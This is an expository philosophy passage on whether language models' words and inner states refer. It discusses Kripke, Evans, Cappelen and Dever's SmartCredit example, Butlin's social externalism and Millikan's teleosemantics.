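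Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. Kripke's requirement excludes cases like the aardvark, in which someone takes a name and starts a new use. Because people are free to do that, they need an intention to ensure continuity when they first pick up a name. Afterwards, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Koch argues that a model's design ensures continuity, since developers build models to keep using words as they are used in the training texts.

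Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this argument needlessly controversial. He thinks it is enough to produce a sentence in a way sensitive to its grammar, as a person can do with a Swahili sentence without understanding it. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that an intention is also needed, because someone whose cough sounds like "go" has not used the word. But a cough isn't produced in a way sensitive to grammar, so Green can exclude it too. And if design can replace intention in Kripke's account, Koch needs to explain why it can't do so in Green's.

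The philosopher Gareth Evans described the community's role differently. He distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it, from the consumers, who only draw on that information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. They depend on people for their words' connection to the world, as does anyone who talks about Aristotle today.

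Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, partly because many people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which person a name refers to. He also allows that influential enough consumers may change a practice, as when a historian spreads a falsehood about Aristotle. *Technohybridism* (2026) considers that possibility for models and examines how a community's use of words changes once people start to read and repeat what models write.

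### Reference through designers' intentions

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) replies to Koch that a model is not a link in a chain of use. Training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where what Kant meant doesn't affect the count.

He nevertheless thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to give true answers. A thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth, although it intends nothing. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and an automatic message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them even if no employee had either in mind. But if an exact duplicate of a language model formed by accident, it would state no truths, because it would have no designers and would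 not be derived from human texts.

The comparison with counting "and" understates what a model picks up from text. The words around "Peano" depend heavily on whom people were using the name for, while the number of "and"s hardly depends on Kant's subject. If people had used "Peano" for someone else, the model would have learned to continue sentences containing the name differently. This dependence is much of what Koch needs. Designers also can't have a separate intention for each name a model uses. At most they intend the model to use names as people do, and then "Peano" refers to Peano only because of the human chain that Wheeler says the model doesn't join.

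The two views differ on a model that researchers train only to study the statistics of words, without wanting true answers. If the model produces the sentence about Peano, Koch can say the sentence is false. Wheeler seems committed to saying that it is neither true nor false, unless some other purpose of the researchers gives it a meaning.

### Training in place of a baptism

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also doubt that Kripke's account fits AI systems as it stands, but they propose to revise it. They argue that philosophers built peculiarities of human beings into the account, and that a more abstract version could cover machines too. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that judges whether loan applicants are high risk. SmartCredit has never taken part in a baptism and does not intend to use a label as others do. But programmers labelled its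 training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network until its answers largely matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this labelling and training connect its output to the property of being high risk.

Suppose, though, that a programmer labelled three reliable borrowers "high risk" by mistake. The output could mean that someone is high risk, or that someone is high risk or one of those three, which is the disjunction problem again. The way training measures error may matter as well. For a borrower who really is high risk, and to whom the network gives a probability p of being so, two common measures are:

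Brier error = (1 − p)²

log error = −log₁₀ p

If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first error rises by less than 2 per cent, while the second rises by half, from 2 to 3. Training with the second measure therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, and two networks trained on the same labels with different measures could sort difficult cases differently.

To choose between possible contents, Cappelen and Dever recommend the theory that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it would let the output's content change with the bank's lending policy while the network and its training stayed the same. Content that depends on users' interests is not original content. The proposal also departs a long way from chains of use, because SmartCredit's connection to risk comes from the correction of its own answers. This makes the account closer to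 Shea's theory of learning from feedback than to Kripke's account of names.

### From words to inner states

Even if a model's words refer, its inner states might not be about anything. A photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano, but no part of the photocopier is, even though the photocopier is part of a causal chain of word use. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether a model itself refers to things when its words do, and Koch also limits his argument to the words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that if reference is more than such a chain, externalism does not fully explain what reference is.

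Burge's argument does concern inner states. In 2021, Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to machines that process only text. His example was a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them. To do this well, it would need to track each patient's condition, so some of its states would have the function of carrying information about rashes or headaches. A bare language model such as GPT-3 has only the function of continuing text, so Butlin thought its states represented only words and their statistics. People could use it to answer questions about the world, but that use could not give its states content because it had played no part in shaping the system.

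The chatbot has never had a headache, so its conception of headaches would be very different from a patient's. Butlin argued that it could share the patient's concept anyway, much as the man with the bad thigh shares his doctor's concept of arthritis. If a user corrected it for calling a felt-tip mark a "tattoo", a well-designed chatbot would change how it used the word. It could also keep track of headaches by relying on users' reports, as a person can keep track of curlews by relying on a friend who recognises their call.

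According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his position. Today's chatbots are themselves language models with further training, so his contrast now applies mostly to stages in training a single system. But he still seems right that the community helps to settle which concept a system has only if the system already has states that function as concepts. The man with the bad thigh already has beliefs and acts on them, and the only question is which beliefs they are.

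One cannot skip the first step by saying that a model's state is about arthritis simply because it helps the model use the word "arthritis" as people do, since parts of the photocopier also help the machine reproduce the word. The model's state is a better candidate because it affects many different answers, including ones that no one has written before. But this only describes how the model uses the state. To say what the state is for, one would still have to ask why training kept it.

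### Whether words depend on selection

On Millikan's account, words have a history of selection. People keep telling each other that it is raining because this often benefits both sides. The hearer takes an umbrella, and the speaker has a dry companion. Each use copies earlier ones, and if hearers stopped responding usefully, speakers would eventually stop using the words. Millikan calls what a word or grammatical form does for both sides its stabilising function. (Shea's stabilisation also covers processes without copying.) A sentence can have such a function even when there is no thought behind a particular use, because the function comes from the earlier uses it copies.

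Grindrod infers that a model's words have meaning if their functions help to explain why the model reproduced them. This excludes the ants, which copied nothing. He also wants to exclude a simple program that picks the most likely next word based only on the last one, because it doesn't capture why people use words where they do. But the program's statistics also come from people who used those words because they worked. If that isn't enough to give the program's words meaning, the larger model must differ in what it has learned about the uses of words, and the meaning of its output then depends partly on its inner states.

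Words fit the definition of selection better than beliefs do. Children copy words from adults, rival expressions compete, and some spread because they are useful. But a new name can refer before it has spread. If parents name their daughter Ada, the name refers to her at once, without having outcompeted any alternative. Millikan could reply that the practice of naming has long been useful, so a new name has the derived function of standing for whoever receives it. But the sexton and the colonists developed their lantern code from feedback alone, with no need for copying, and a newcomer could have learned it from them even if no rival code had ever existed. So it appears that a convention can begin and spread without selection among signals.

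Selection is harder to remove from the minds of the people who start a convention. Ada's parents must think about her before they can name her, and on standard teleosemantics their thoughts have content only because of natural selection. If a model takes over the name "Ada", the name's reference would then depend on human evolution, even if nothing in the model's own training counted as selection. Avoiding this would require a language whose first speakers had no ancestors. Suppose several Swampmen learned to signal to one another as the sexton and the colonists did. On Shea's theory, their signals could come to mean something, and a network trained on records of those signals might take over their meaning with no evolution in its past. Millikan would deny that the signals meant anything.
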